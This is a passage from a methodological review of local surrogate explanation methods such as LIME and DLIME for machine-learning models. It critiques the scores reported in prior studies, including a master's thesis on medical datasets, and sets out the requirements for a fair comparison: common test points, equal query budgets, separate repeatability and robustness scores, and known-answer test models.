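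DLIME's robustness is also strangely low. Two neighbours in the same cluster should get the same explanation and score 1, so an average of 0.51 on the digits dataset would require at least a quarter of the nearest neighbours to be in different clusters, even if those clusters had exactly opposite explanations. This version of DLIME may have used many small clusters or differed from the original in some other way.

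*AL-DLIME* (Holm, 2023), a master's thesis, compared LIME and DLIME with a new variant that fits its surrogate to the patients about whom a logistic regression is least certain. Holm used random forests on four medical datasets and measured how many of the forest's most important features each explanation included, both with and without standardising the data. In the last column below, I calculated what a random choice of features would score.

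| Dataset | LIME, standardised | LIME, original | DLIME, standardised | DLIME, original | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Ovarian cancer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Heart disease | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

DLIME did about as well as chance. On the pancreatic data, the explanation and the forest's list each contained six of the eight features, so they had to share at least four, and DLIME's score of 0.67 is the lowest possible. Both methods scored 0.90 on the standardised heart data, which is also the lowest possible score because each list contained ten of the 11 features.

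The forest's list is global, so a good local explanation could differ from it, and LIME's wide default kernel may have helped LIME match it. But locality alone doesn't easily explain why DLIME agreed with the list no better than chance, especially since DLIME's clusters are so large. A more likely cause is that DLIME has difficulty separating correlated measurements.

Holm also found that the accuracy of DLIME's predicted classes was closer to the forest's accuracy than LIME's was. On the standardised heart data, the forest and DLIME both scored 0.870 and LIME scored 0.647. In most of the tests where she removed features and retrained, DLIME's scores equal the forest's to three decimals. That is surprisingly close for a linear surrogate, and I suspect some of these scores were calculated using the forest's own predictions.

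### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test needs common held-out points, because every surrogate has an advantage on the region it was fitted to. We can see this in our running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3·[x₂ > 1] at (1, 0.9). A narrow surrogate uses the exact derivatives, 2 and 0. A wide one is the best linear fit over a square with a half-width of 0.5, with slopes of 2 and 4.32. These are their mean squared errors on two sets of test points, spread evenly over a small square and a large one:

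| Surrogate | Half-width 0.05 | Half-width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.000001 | 3.81 |
| Wide | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Each surrogate wins easily when the comparison uses its own neighbourhood. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) therefore tests each surrogate on both its own neighbourhood and its rival's. A full table of these scores is more informative than any single score.

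Someone still has to choose the neighbourhood for a local explanation. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) compares several neighbourhoods and finds that each draws different information from the black-box model and so produces a different explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the neighbourhood, and propose a checklist for reporting them.

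The test should also include a separate measure of error close to the target. In Burger's experiment on a two-feature classification problem, a logistic surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 of the target. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the average.

Each method should use the same number of queries, including any used to tune it. Because DLIME reuses the same queries for every explanation, a fair comparison would report the number of queries needed for one explanation and for many. If DLIME has the training data, LIME should have it too, as it does in joint sampling.

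Repeatability and robustness need separate scores. For a random method, the robustness test should use the same random seed for both inputs, so that sampling noise doesn't count as sensitivity to the input. A deterministic method is always perfectly repeatable, so its repeatability score is uninformative, and both methods should also be tested on retrained models.

The last requirement is a known answer where possible. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) evaluates explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes models, whose log-odds are exact sums of contributions from individual features. Because these models are additive on that scale, like the ranking GAM, tests on them can't reveal the errors that interactions cause in T-Explainer or a fractional design. A better test model would have interactions, correlated inputs and different important features in different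 regions.

### The comparisons that are missing

None of the five studies meets all of these requirements:

| Study | Deterministic against random | Common test points | Equal queries | Repeatability | Robustness | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | No | Not needed | Same sample sizes | No | No | Yes |
| Burger | No | Yes | Same sample sizes | Yes | No | No |
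| Patel | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | Yes | Unclear | Not matched | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holm | Yes | Targets only | Not matched | Yes | No | Global only |

The three studies with the best controls don't include a deterministic method, and controls are weaker in the two that include DLIME. Among the papers that introduced a method, the MAPLE paper comes closest to a controlled comparison of fidelity, since Plumb and colleagues scored MAPLE and LIME on the same kind of random points around each instance. But they didn't match the number of model queries or test retrained forests.

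To isolate the effect of the random draw, a study must remove only the draw and keep the neighbourhood the same. Garreau and von Luxburg nearly do this by comparing LIME's exact limit with the average of 100 runs, and they find that the two agree. I know of no similar test on real rows, such as one that compares using DLIME's whole cluster with drawing randomly from that cluster. T-Explainer still needs a comparison with LIME that uses the same number of model queries and a fixed seed, and Green LIME needs one on real data with more than one feature. For images, the obvious missing test is a comparison of MindfulLIME with MPS-LIME.

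Zhang and colleagues' synthetic data would suit a first test, because a different set of three features determines the label in each of its six regions. The black-box model should be the rule that generated the labels, since a trained forest may not have learned it. DLIME, a method using the 150 nearest rows, T-Explainer and LIME could each be given 500 queries to find the right three features. The computation would be modest, since Patel's whole experiment, with more than 8,600 explanations, took 62 minutes on 12 processor cores.
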